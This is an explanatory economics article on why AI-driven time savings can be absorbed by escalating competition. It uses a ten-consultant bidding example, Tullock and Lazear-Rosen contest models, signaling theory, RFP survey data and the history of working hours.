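# When AI productivity gains are absorbed by escalating competition instead of freed time

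## Where saved time can go

When a tool makes a task faster, people who compete through that task may respond by doing more of it, until they work as long as before and nobody has pulled ahead. Suppose ten consultants bid for a city contract every quarter. Each spends 40 hours on a proposal, and one wins. Then all ten get an AI system that lets them write the same proposal in four hours. One consultant spends the 36 hours she saves adding a risk register, a costed timetable and a mock-up of the finished work to her next bid. She wins, the other nine see why, and a year later all ten spend 40 hours on a proposal again. The proposals are much longer and look better, but nine of the ten consultants still lose each time.

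US federal agencies have seen something similar when they send out requests for information (RFIs), to learn what the market can offer, and requests for proposals (RFPs), to invite bids. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser on AI at the Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that a request used to draw maybe 10 responses and now draws 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us" (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). These are one official's round numbers, given at a conference, and they don't show how long bidders now work. In the example the same ten people write more, whereas at the Department easier writing seems to have brought in firms that would not have bothered to respond before.

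### Six fates of a saving

Nothing obliged the consultants to spend their free hours on longer proposals. The saving could have gone to at least five other places.

| Fate | What the ten consultants would do | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Send the old proposal and go home early | The consultants |
| More output that people value (rebound) | Use the hours for extra work that clients want | Clients and consultants |
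| Higher pay or profit | Charge the same fees while bidding costs them less | The consultants or their firms |
| Lower prices | Cut their fees to win | The city |
| Fewer staff | Let their proposal writers go | The firms, at the writers' expense |
| Escalation | Write longer proposals | None of the ten |

Some workers appear to take the time they save as leisure on the job. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) of the Bank of Korea surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half of them saved almost nothing. Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly kept the saving as slack within the working day. These are workers' own estimates, and the correlation shows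 only that people who saved more time did not report more extra output than people who saved less. Suh and Oh's explanation, that many salaried workers have fixed output targets, is still plausible. Such workers have less reason to turn saved time into extra output than bidders competing for a contract.

Leisure can also mean a shorter working week, such as the 15-hour week Keynes forecast. The economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week for everyone come to the same number of hours worked. The difference is who gets the time off. *AI Productivity and Labor* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reported modest evidence of job cuts as of February 2026, mainly in entry-level jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Elsewhere, firms had mostly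 moved people between tasks.

Many employers would rather fill the saved hours with more work. Michael Manos, chief technology officer at the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and "now I can get 20 hours of work". Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting firm KPMG in the US, expects a higher volume of work and more staff. It isn't clear from either remark whether customers value the extra work itself or whether it only helps the firm keep up with rivals who are also producing more.

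Competition can also pass the saving to customers. According to McKinsey Quarterly, competition tends to erode productivity gains, so that customers benefit more than the companies that adopted the technology. That is a consultancy's judgement, but it follows from ordinary price theory. The ten consultants face as much competition as any firm in a price war, but they compete by writing rather than by cutting fees, so they use up the saving instead of passing it to the city.

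### Escalation and rebound

Escalation happens inside a contest, which is a competition where rivals spend effort or money to win a prize and the losers can't recover what they spent. The prize in the example is the city's contract. In other contests it is a job, a grant, a sale or an hour of a reader's time. The outlay is the total that all the rivals put in, which was 400 hours per contract before the AI arrived and still 400 hours a year later. Their output, measured in pages, rose perhaps tenfold over that year. Escalation is this kind of rise, in which every rival produces more but their relative positions stay the same. The 360 hours the AI could have saved on each contract are an absorbed gain, because they became neither leisure nor anything else that people value.

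Rebound looks much the same from outside. The term comes from energy economics, and Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2014), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, illustrate it with an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 of them. If the owner runs it longer because cooling is now cheaper, and this uses up 1 of the 10, the rebound is 10%. Gillingham and colleagues argue that the owner must value the extra cooling, having chosen it at the new price, so they reject the common view that rebound is a failure of the technology. On their account, extra use lowers total welfare only if it harms other people more than it benefits the user.

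The harm to others from energy use is mostly pollution, but in a contest it falls on the rivals and is large. The ten consultants are competing for one contract, so whatever an extra draft adds to one consultant's chance of winning, it takes from the other nine. Each consultant wants the extra draft, given what the others are doing, but the drafts take hours and gain the group nothing. We can infer that the air conditioner is worth having from the fact that someone chose it, but we can't infer the same about the extra draft.

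One way to tell rebound from escalation is to imagine every rival cutting output by the same proportion, so that their relative positions stayed the same. The extra work was rebound if people would still want the missing output, and escalation if hardly anyone would miss it.

An extra vaccine dose passes the test easily, because if every manufacturer made half as many doses, people who wanted protection would go without. Even if the manufacturers compete hard for sales, the extra doses are still rebound, so competition alone does not produce escalation. An extra draft of a bid mostly fails the test, because if all ten consultants went from ten drafts back to five, the same one would probably win and the city would have less to read.

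An extra advertisement may only offset a rival's, or it may help buyers. If two soft-drink makers both halve their advertising, they will probably keep roughly the same market shares, and few drinkers will mind. But some advertisements tell people about a product they had never heard of, and if every seller cut those, some buyers would never find the product they wanted.

Real cases are often mixtures too. In *Folk Wisdom Reversal*, Berry, who worked at the consultancy McKinsey in the early 1980s, recalls that spreadsheets, word processing, desktop publishing and slide software each gave an advantage to the few who had it at first, but soon everyone expected it, "and you spend the same amount of time". Berry also grants that budgets became more detailed in ways that help a company and that documents communicate better. By the test, the extra work that went into those improvements was rebound.

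It therefore matters which part of a task AI makes easier. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of academic journals in which authors divide their effort between a paper's substance and its polish. In the model, the amount of valuable research falls when AI makes polishing easier. It rises when AI makes carrying out the research easier, but only up to a limit, because someone still has to come up with an original idea and interpret the results. A single AI system can make both polishing and carrying out research easier.

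### What a proposal is worth when everyone has a good one

A good is positional when its value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. Proposals are almost purely positional. The best of ten wins the contract whether all ten are thin or thorough, and the second-best earns nothing, however good it is.

The old proposals did help the city judge consultants, though. An action is a costly signal of ability if less able people find it harder to perform. The city could learn something about a consultant who had managed forty hours of clear, well-organised writing. It learns less once AI gives everyone clear writing. Federal News Network's commentary on federal contracting, *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), describes written proposals as becoming "the minimum expectation, not the competitive advantage". Wilkinson reports that US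 Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked vendors how it should tell demonstrated capability from generated text.

*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the same problem for research assistants competing for PhD places. AI raises every assistant's productivity by the same amount in the model. More of them then have strong records, but the number of places doesn't change, so a strong record gives a smaller chance of admission. The assistants can end up worse off than before.

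The thought experiment about equal cuts has a limit, because proposals also act as signals. If the consultants cut them to nothing, the city would have no basis for choosing. Some of the writing helps the city choose well, and only the writing beyond that is escalation.

### Why attention is the bottleneck

In most of these contests, an evaluator has to read the output. The evaluator is the person or body whose limited attention decides the outcome, such as an employer, a reviewer, a procurement officer or a reader in a bookshop. AI makes text easy to produce, but evaluators still have the same number of hours to read it. At one hour per response, Chaudhry's old pile of 10 took a little over a working day, while a pile of 500 would take one person twelve and a half weeks.

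In the UK, Local Government Lawyer warns councils that they too should expect more tenders with no more staff to score them. It adds that bidders who feed the same invitation to tender into similar tools may submit nearly identical answers, so evaluators would also learn less from each hour of reading. Inside companies, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes teams that generate large batches of code suggestions or test cases overnight because drafts take almost no effort to produce. Judging the results then becomes the scarce skill. In publishing, where books compete for readers' attention, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) finds that books with substantial AI text reach the catalogue faster than revenue arrives to support them.

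Evaluators can use AI too. According to Wilkinson, the Defense Department told bidders in 2026 that it might use AI to summarise proposals and flag their weaknesses, while officials would make every final decision. This may well clear the backlog, but bidders would still be competing for a single contract and would have the same reason to outdo each other.

Where saved time goes depends heavily on how closely evaluators look. Standard contest models assume a fixed link between effort and success. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) instead models peer review so that the benefit of an author's polishing depends on how hard the reviewers work. AI makes polishing easier for authors, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to hand in something that merely resembles a review.

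### How absorption would show up in data

If escalating competition has absorbed the saved time, output per person should rise while hours stay about the same, each attempt should succeed less often, and results should be no better for the people the contest serves. These signs should appear together, since any one of them could have another explanation. For example, rebound also raises output without changing hours, and success rates also fall in a recession.

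Figures from the bidding business are available for three of the four. The software vendor Loopio and the profession's trade body survey about 1,500 people a year who answer RFPs for a living. The 2024 figures come from Loopio's *RFP Response Trends & Benchmarks Report* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from its *RFP Response Trends & Benchmarks* (2026).

| Average per team | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
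|---|---|---|
| Share of teams using AI | 34% to 68% | 68% to 79% |
| Bids submitted in the year | 175 to 153 | 153 to 166 |
| Hours per bid | 30 to 25 (writing only) | 35 to 33 (whole process) |
| Hours on bids in the year | 5,250 to 3,825 | 5,355 to 5,478 |
| Share of bids won | 43% to 45% | 45% to 39% |

The second year's results come close to the pattern of competition absorbing saved time. Teams submitted 8% more bids and spent about 2% more total hours on them, but won a smaller share. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 65 wins per team, down from 69 the year before. Half of the respondents named a lack of capacity as a top challenge, up from 31%. Loopio, which sells software for answering RFPs and so has an incentive to advertise time savings, concedes that saving two hours per bid is little "compared to the promise of AI" and blames rising expectations and tougher competition.

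The first year's data are evidence against escalation. AI use doubled, but teams wrote fewer bids, spent 27% fewer hours writing them and won slightly more often. Escalation may take time to start. In the 2024 survey, 61% of teams planned to answer more RFPs the following year, up from 49%. The economy is a serious rival explanation, and Loopio itself relies on it. Buyers under financial pressure compare more vendors, and 68% of the teams that bid more in 2025 said they had received more requests. The win rate also fell sharply in North America, to 37%, but rose to 47% in the UK, a difference that is hard to explain by AI alone.

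Buyers would have to provide the data on the fourth sign, whether the results improved. A city could compare how often its contracts finished late or over budget before and after the bidders started using AI.

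## What contest models predict when effort gets cheaper

The ten consultants who went back to 40-hour proposals behaved almost exactly as the standard economic model of a contest predicts. The economist Gordon Tullock published that model in 1980, and Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies it to lobbying, lawsuits, research prizes and bids for contracts. In its simplest form, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of everything the rivals produce. A consultant who writes 100 of the 1,000 pages the city receives has a 10% chance of the contract. Pages stand for anything that takes money or time and makes a bid more likely to win.

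### Why the cost of a page drops out

Suppose N rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each page costs c to produce. A rival who writes x pages, when all the rivals together write X, can expect a profit of

V·x/X − c·x

One more page raises her chance of winning by about (X − x)/X². She keeps writing until the value of that extra chance has fallen to the cost of the page:

V(X − x)/X² = c

The rivals are identical, so they all write the same amount and X equals Nx. Substituting this and solving for x gives

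x = (N − 1)V/(N²c)

If the cost of a page, c, falls to a tenth of its previous level, each rival writes ten times as many pages. Each rival's spending is the number of pages times c, which equals (N − 1)V/N², and all N rivals together spend V(N − 1)/N. Neither amount depends on c, so making pages cheaper does not change spending.

Suppose the city's contract is worth $100,000 to whichever of the ten consultants wins it, and a page costs $100. Each consultant writes 90 pages and spends $9,000. She has a 10% chance of winning, so her average profit is $1,000. When AI cuts the cost to $10 a page, she writes 900 pages, still spends $9,000 and still makes $1,000 on average. The total outlay is $90,000 both times, so rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the rivals spend competing for it, stays at 90%. The 900 pages that the ten originally wrote between them would now cost $9,000,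 so the absorbed gain is $81,000 per contract.

The consultants won't all stay at 90 pages, because one more page would add $100 to a consultant's expected winnings and cost her only $10. If the other nine did stay at 90, the tenth would do best by writing about 2,040 pages, which would give her a 72% chance of winning. The others have the same incentive to write more, and they all settle at 900 pages each.

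The result also follows from counting dollars instead of pages. Everyone pays the same price per page, so a consultant's share of the pages equals her share of the spending. The consultants are therefore choosing how many dollars to spend, and the price change does not alter that contest. The argument works wherever the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of rivals' outputs. Corchón expects this to hold in many contests because the odds should not depend on whether effort is measured in minutes or hours.

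The result also holds when luck plays no part. In an all-pay contest, the highest spender wins for certain and everyone else still loses what they spent. High-frequency trading, where the fastest order wins, is close to this. Hillman and Samet (1987) show in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* that no fixed level of spending can be stable in such a contest, because a rival could always beat it by adding a dollar. Rivals therefore have to choose their spending at random. When there are two, each is equally likely to pick any amount between zero and V, the value of the prize. When there are more, each tends to pick smaller amounts. Total spending averages exactly V however many rivals there are, so when a page costs less to produce, they again produce more pages instead of spending less.

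The outlay in Tullock's model does change with how strongly output sways the evaluator. Corchón covers a version in which pages count for less. If a rival's weight in the draw rises only with the square root of her pages, the outlay is half as large, or $45,000 for the ten consultants. If the city ignores the proposals and picks a winner at random, nobody spends anything.

How costs rise with effort matters too. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the formula for the case where each page costs more than the one before. If doubling the pages quadruples the cost, the ten consultants use up 45% of the prize rather than 90%. Cutting all costs by the same proportion doesn't change that share. But AI systems don't tire as people do, so AI may well flatten the cost curve as well as lower it. If the nine-hundredth page became as easy as the first, the share used up would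 double to 90%.

The formula also breaks down when the cost of effort is zero, because it then gives an infinite number of pages. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions the surge in research funding proposals, which people have linked to AI pushing the cost of effort close to zero. The paper leaves to future work a model in which AI can replace or add to a contestant's effort. In practice, something else has to stop the growth, such as a page limit or an evaluator who stops reading.

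### When only some rivals have the tool

The derivation assumed that everyone's costs fall together. If one of two rivals gets the AI first, both spend less. With costs c1 and c2, each spends V·c1·c2/(c1 + c2)². Two equal rivals competing for $100,000 spend $25,000 each. If AI gives one a tenfold cost advantage, each spends about $8,300, and the one with AI wins 10 times in 11. The other gains little from writing another expensive page because it hardly changes the odds, and the leader doesn't need to write as many pages against a rival who is putting in less effort.

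The leader's expected profit rises from $25,000 to about $82,600, while the laggard's falls to about $800. The laggard therefore has a strong incentive to get the same tool. Once she does, each again has an expected profit of $25,000, but they produce ten times as many pages as they did at the start.

Corchón's general solution for unequal costs applies to the ten consultants at every stage of AI adoption, with a page costing $10 for those who have AI and $100 for those who don't.

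| Consultants with AI | Consultants who still bid | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $90,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $18,700 |
| 2 | 2 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 3 | $66,700 |
| 5 | 5 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $90,000 |

The first adopter wins 90% of the time against nine rivals who each submit 11 pages. When a second consultant adopts, the eight without AI are better off not bidding. Total spending then rises with each new adopter until it returns to its original level. Real firms would not drop out as readily, since they have staff to keep busy and can't be sure which rivals have AI. Still, the model implies that a survey taken early in the spread of a tool could find large savings that later disappear. The survey of bid teams is consistent with this, since hours fell in the first year and rose slightly in the second.

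Spending also depends on how easily a lead can be reversed. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, model rivals who meet in a long series of battles. In a tug-of-war, where the first to get far enough ahead wins, early luck discourages the rival who falls behind, and total spending stays well below the prize however long the series. Spending comes close to the full prize when leads are easy to reverse, for example when a player must win many battles in a row. They use this to explain Red Queen races, in which species or firms must keep improving just to hold their position. If each new AI model erased the advantage someone had gained from the previous one, spending would stay high for the same reason.

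### Cheaper entry

AI can also make it cheaper to enter the contest. In Tullock's model, each of N rivals for a prize worth V expects a profit of V/N². Suppose entering also costs a fixed sum beyond the cost of writing the pages, such as the income a consultant gives up by not doing other work. Rivals keep entering until one more would push the profit below that sum. With a $100,000 prize, ten consultants enter if the sum is $1,000, and a hundred enter if it falls to $10.

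In both cases the contest uses up the entire prize. Ten entrants together spend $90,000 on pages and $10,000 on entering, and a hundred entrants together spend $99,000 on pages and $1,000 on entering. Early writers on lobbying assumed this full dissipation. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, describes their work as saying that people spend $1 to capture $1. Cornes and Hartley (2001) prove that total spending approaches the prize in large contests even when rivals differ, provided that the first bit of effort does not have an unlimited effect.

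Many new entrants affect the data differently from escalation within a fixed group. With pages at $10, each of the hundred consultants writes 99 pages rather than 900, but her chance of winning is 1% rather than 10%. Someone who measured only the hours spent on each bid would conclude that AI had saved time.

Hillman and Samet's all-pay contest behaves similarly when the rules require a minimum outlay. The minimum keeps some people out, and in a very large field total spending falls short of the prize by that amount. If the prize is $100,000 and a valid bid costs at least $5,000, the rivals together spend about $95,000 on average. A tool that cut the minimum to $500 would raise their total to about $99,500. Hillman and Samet find that spending also falls short when rivals dislike risk.

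### When luck comes in fixed amounts

Cheaper effort can even raise the outlay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, model two workers competing for promotion. Each worker's output is the skill he has invested in plus a random amount of luck, and the one with more output gets the higher salary. What matters is the difference between the two outputs rather than their ratio. Each worker invests until

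marginal cost of skill = (winner's pay − loser's pay) × g(0)

Here g(0) measures how likely a close finish is, and so how often a little more output would decide the result. If luck varies a lot, close finishes are rare and g(0) is small.

Now suppose that producing x units costs cx²/2, so the marginal cost, cx, rises with output. Each worker then produces (pay gap × g(0))/c and spends (pay gap × g(0))²/(2c). Since c is in both denominators, a lower c raises spending as well as output.

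Suppose the pay gap is $100,000 and luck is such that one more unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of winning. With c at $1, each worker produces 100 units and spends $5,000. If a tool cuts c to 25 cents, each produces 400 units and spends $20,000, but still wins half the time. A unit adds as much to the chance of winning as before, however much the other worker produces, because luck still varies by the same amount. In Tullock's contest, if everyone produces ten times as many pages, each page adds only a tenth as much.

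The rise can't go on forever because, as Lazear and Rosen point out, their solution exists only when chance plays a large enough part. If c fell to 10 cents in the example, the formula would have each worker spend $50,000 for an even chance at a prize worth $100,000 more than the loser's, and either worker would do better by giving up.

Whether the odds of winning depend on ratios or on differences between competitors is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by contest. A bid that is 10% longer than rival bids may have the same advantage at any length, in which case the ratio matters. A sales contest in which a lucky order is worth $20,000 looks more like Lazear and Rosen's tournament, where the difference matters.

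### A ceiling on useful output

Suppose the city refuses to read beyond page 90. The consultants were already writing 90 pages each at the old price, so the limit has no effect until AI lowers the price to $10 a page. Without the limit, each would then write 900 pages, but pages beyond 90 now earn them nothing. Each therefore spends $900, total spending falls from $90,000 to $9,000, and the consultants keep the other $81,000 as money or free time. If the price falls further, they keep those savings too.

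The ceiling can also come from the task itself. Some tasks have a natural end, such as filling in a form correctly or translating a text accurately. If every rival can reach that point with little effort, further work gives none of them an advantage.

A ceiling works only if it covers everything that sways the evaluator. If the city limits pages but is also swayed by mock-ups and site visits, the consultants will compete on those, and they may spend the saved $81,000 there. A ceiling also leaves the city with ten proposals at the limit and less to tell them apart.

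### Output that someone wants

So far the extra pages have been worthless to everyone but their authors, but they could also be useful to the city. After the price cut, the ten consultants still spend $90,000 in total but produce 9,000 pages instead of 900. If the city gets $2 worth of useful ideas from each page, including those in losing bids, it is $16,200 better off at no extra cost to anyone. In the terms used for the air conditioner, that part of the increase is rebound.

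Corchón analyses a case in which the prize grows with what the rivals produce, as the value of a patent may grow with the research behind it. If each page adds $5 to the prize, a page that costs $10 has a net cost of only $5, because on average its author gets back the $5 it adds. She therefore writes 1,800 pages rather than 900. Together the consultants now spend $180,000, more than the original prize, but the prize has grown to $190,000, so their profits are still $1,000 each. If a page cost less than $5, it would pay for itself, and people would write it with or without a contest.

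This is why Corchón separates contests a planner would want to stop, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from those she might subsidise, such as research and development. Lazear and Rosen's tournament fits the second group because the employer sells what the workers produce. They show that a well-chosen pay gap leads workers to invest exactly as much as a piece rate would, so the competition itself wastes nothing.

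### When the effort is a signal

An evaluator may also learn something about the contestants from a contest. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how education can provide this information even if students learn nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to complete, they will be the ones who get one, and employers can pay graduates more because a degree signals ability. Producing this information takes all the effort that students put into getting their degrees.

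Frankel and Kartik ask how much of the benefit of signaling is used up by the effort it takes. They compare what a person spends on the signal with what she gains from being seen at her true ability rather than as the least able. If she gains $20,000 and spends $10,000, effort uses up half the benefit. They study situations in which more able people always send larger signals, so an evaluator can infer ability from the signal.

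Their main result is that the wasted share does not depend on how hard the signal is to send. Signals are believable only if no applicant can gain by passing herself off as the one ranked just above her in ability. The extra signal needed to do so must therefore take effort that exactly offsets her gain. The rewards determine how much effort each step up the ranking takes, and the size of the signal adjusts to match. If AI cuts the effort per page to a tenth, each step requires ten times as many pages.

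In symbols, let a person of ability θ who sends signal a pay D(a)·S(θ). D is the difficulty of the signal, which is the same for everyone. S is the strain it puts on that person, which falls as ability rises. Her reward for being seen as θ is s·B(θ), where s is the size of the stakes. For a small step up the line, the gain sB′(θ) must equal S(θ) times the increase in D. Adding up all the steps from the bottom gives

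D = s ∫₀^θ B′(t)/S(t) dt

Her cost is S(θ) times this, and dividing by her reward gives the wasted share:

W(θ) = [S(θ)/B(θ)] ∫₀^θ B′(t)/S(t) dt

Both D and s have gone. Easier signals don't reduce the waste, and neither do lower stakes.

The formula becomes very simple when two elasticities are constant. The benefit elasticity, β, is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived ability rises by 1%. The strain elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when actual ability rises by 1%. With B = θ^β and S = θ^(−σ), the wasted share is

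W = β/(β + σ)

and it is the same for everyone. In the usual textbook example both elasticities are 1, so people waste half the benefit. Suppose someone of ability 10 earns $10,000 from being recognised, and someone of ability 20 earns $20,000. The first writes 50 pages at a cost of $5,000, and the second writes 200 pages at a cost of $10,000. After a tenfold price cut they write 500 and 2,000 pages, and pay what they paid before.

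In a contest with one prize, β depends on the number of rivals. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person of ability θ beats nine rivals with probability θ⁹. A 1% increase in her ability raises her chance of winning by about 9%, so β is 9. If σ is 1, the waste is 9/10. With N contestants it is (N − 1)/N, as in Tullock's model. The waste rises with the number of rivals and falls with the number of prizes.

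The waste is independent of difficulty only if cost can be separated into a part that depends on the signal and a part that depends on the person. Otherwise, a general fall in costs can raise or lower the waste. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, able people lose their advantage as signals get bigger, and the waste rises from half the benefit towards all of it as stakes rise relative to costs. In another, their advantage grows, and the waste falls towards a third of the benefit.

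### If AI removes the able sender's advantage

A tool that lets everyone write with a tenth of the effort does not change σ. But many AI tools seem likely to lower it, because they help poor writers more than good ones. In the ten-person contest, cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 raises the waste from 90% to 99%, because good writers have to do much more to produce something a weaker rival would not bother to copy.

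When σ is zero, weak applicants can send any signal as easily as strong ones, so signals reveal nothing about ability. The evaluator has to treat all applicants alike, and applicants have no reason to put much effort into signaling. As AI narrows the gap between writers, that effort could therefore stay high or even rise, then collapse when the evaluator stops treating writing as evidence. How people behave just before that point is less certain, because Frankel and Kartik study only cases in which signals still reveal everyone's ability. Economists can test this idea using cover letters from the job site Freelancer.com.

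Whether losing a signal is harmful depends on how much people differ in ability. Frankel and Kartik also consider employers who invest more in workers they believe to be able, which gives information real value. When β is 2, signalling is worth the effort only if the standard deviation of ability, divided by its mean, exceeds √(2/σ). That threshold is 1 when σ is 2, and 2 when σ is 0.5. Society does better to skip the signals and treat everyone as average if people are fairly similar, but doing so loses important information if they differ a great deal.

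Making the task harder doesn't help, since difficulty drops out of the formula. Frankel and Kartik apply this to university entrance exams, where making the test easier or harder need not change the total burden on students. A test that favours able students more strongly would reduce the waste. Wang expects something similar among research assistants, some of whom use AI to produce polished routine work with little thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering". In Wang's model, recommendation letters still matter only if they describe creative work that a supervisor watched the assistant do.

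### The evaluator's bill

These sums leave out the cost of reading. At two minutes a page, the city needs 30 hours to read the original 900 pages and 300 hours to read 9,000. If an hour of an official's time costs $60, the cost of reading rises from $1,800 to $18,000. Adding the consultants' $90,000 brings the cost of awarding a $100,000 contract to $108,000. The combined total can therefore exceed the prize, even though this model limits the consultants' own spending to the value of the prize.

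Each bid adds to the city's work. Suppose logging a bid and checking the firm's eligibility takes an hour, however short the bid is. Going from ten bidders to a hundred then adds 90 hours of work. A consultant deciding whether to bid weighs her own time and expenses against her chance of winning. She doesn't count the city's hours, so more consultants bid than would if they had to pay for that time.

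An overloaded evaluator may start to skim, which changes contestants' incentives. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, the share of reviewers who read the paper drops suddenly once AI-written reports become good enough to pass, because people who would have declined to review now accept and submit one. Polishing a paper then does less to improve its chances, so authors polish less and are better off, while editors choose papers using worse information. Authors gain free time in this case, but only because selection has become more random.

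### What people do in laboratory contests

Economists have run Tullock's contest many times with volunteers and real money, and the volunteers spend more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed these studies and found that the median overspending was 72%. If the ten consultants overspent by that much, each would spend about $15,500 rather than $9,000. Together they would spend about $155,000 on a $100,000 prize, so the average consultant would lose money.

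Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, reanalysed Sheremeta's 39 results from 30 experiments. Each additional rival was associated with about 21 percentage points more overspending. People who played only once overspent about 45 points more than people who played repeatedly against changing opponents, which suggests that inexperience explains part of the excess. People also spent more when given more to spend, up to a point. One explanation is that a wider range of choices leaves more room for mistakes. AI widens the range of what a bidder can produce, so it might have a similar effect.

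The evidence is rough because all 30 experiments took place in the US or western Europe, and the data lacked the sample sizes and standard errors that Chowdhury and Marini needed to give more precise results more weight. Overconfidence is another possible cause. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024) shows that when more than two rivals overestimate what their effort achieves, they can together spend more than the prize is worth. With only two rivals, overconfidence lowers spending. It also draws more people into the contest.

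Contest theory predicts the direction of changes in effort better than the amount people spend. According to Sheremeta's *Experimental Research on Contests* (2018), most of its predictions about what raises or lowers effort hold up despite the overspending, including the discouragement effect, in which both sides spend less when one has a clear advantage. But the data that Chowdhury and Marini pooled don't measure how much effort cost, so they can't confirm that people spend the same total when each unit gets cheaper. If experience brings spending down, a new tool may raise it for a while, because nobody yet has much practice competing with it.

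## Positional goods and the long record of working hours

Productivity rose for well over a century before AI chatbots existed, so the history of working hours lets us test these models over a much longer period than AI yet can. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher by 2030. He thought people would still need some work to feel content, and suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. According to a Project Syndicate commentary, developed countries have become about as rich as he expected, but most people with jobs still work about 40 hours a week.

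Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above other people. Hunger is an absolute need, and wanting the best house in the street is a relative one. He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. He still expected people to turn to other things once they had satisfied their absolute needs, and he did not estimate how much of their work served the relative ones.

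### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that stay scarce however much an economy produces, such as lakeside land and the top jobs in companies. As people get richer, they spend more of their income competing for these goods. Education was one of Hirsch's main examples. If every applicant has a degree, employers can ask for a master's, and people study longer to get the same job.

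American records are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. Ramey and Francis (2009) estimated how Americans spent their time from 1900 to 2005. Young people did much less paid work by the end of the century, but almost all the hours they gained went into school. Some of that schooling taught them useful skills and some only kept them level with their classmates, and we can't tell from the hours alone how much did each.

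The economist Robert Frank argues that this competition spreads through spending. When the richest people build bigger houses, those just below them come to see that size as normal and build bigger too, and so on down the income scale. A family in the middle may then work longer to keep up, even if its own pay hasn't changed. In *Expenditure Cascades* (2014), Frank, Levine and Dijk found that US states and large counties where inequality grew faster in the 1990s also had larger increases in bankruptcies, divorces and long commutes. These are correlations, and places where inequality rises quickly probably differ from others in several ways.

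People who compete by spending also waste less effort than the consultants who write pages nobody reads. A nurse who works Saturdays to afford a house near a good school treats patients during those hours, and the extra money she bids goes to the seller. She and the other bidders have less free time than they would like, but their extra work is still useful to someone.

### Long hours as a signal

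Rivals can also compete on hours. In a 1976 paper, George Akerlof described a "rat race" in which workers choose between assembly lines running at different speeds. Choosing a fast line signals ability, since able workers find the speed easier to bear. They choose a faster line than they would like, because on a slower one they would be paid like their less able colleagues.

Suppose a law firm pays associates, its junior lawyers, an extra $20,000 a year if it believes they are keen. A keen associate values an hour of free time a week at $1,000 a year, and a less keen one values it at $2,000. Less keen associates would gain by copying any number of extra hours fewer than ten, so keen ones have to work ten to stand out. They give up free time worth $10,000 to them, half of the extra pay.

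Where employers judge people by their hours, higher productivity does little to change the competition among workers. AI may cut the time it takes to draft a contract, but someone who is judged on staying until nine in the evening still has to stay until nine.

A smaller example shows why no one cuts their hours unilaterally. Ana and Ben are competing for one partnership, worth $100,000 to either of them. Each values the free time lost by working 60 hours a week instead of 40 at $30,000. Whoever works longer gets the partnership, and if they work the same hours, each has an even chance. The table gives their expected gains in thousands of dollars, with Ana's first.

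| | Ben works 40 hours | Ben works 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works 40 hours | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| Ana works 60 hours | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

Ana gains $20,000 by working 60 hours instead of 40, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So they both work 60 hours and expect $20,000 each, although they would expect $50,000 each if they both worked 40.

The result depends on the numbers. If the extra hours cost each of them more than $50,000, both would stay at 40. If the firm paid each of them $35,000 for the extra work, both would be better off at 60 hours than at 40, so there would be no trap.

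To find out whether people are in Ana's position, researchers have to ask whether they would like everyone to work less, because Ana would refuse to cut only her own hours. For *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) surveyed associates at two large law firms. Partners in such firms share their income, so they want new partners who will work hard without supervision, and they use associates' billable hours, the time charged to clients, to judge who will. According to Frank's 1997 article *The Frame of Reference as a Public Good*, associates could choose between their current situation and a 10% cut in hours and pay for everyone, and they chose the cut by a wide margin. Landers and colleagues conclude that associates work inefficiently long hours.

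Two firms are a small sample, and later polls of lawyers are less informative about rivalry. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, an unscientific online survey of 2,377 associates, 84.2% said they would accept lower pay for a lower billable-hours requirement, and almost a third wanted to cut their hours by 20%. These answers show that associates dislike their hours, but they don't establish that rivalry is the cause.

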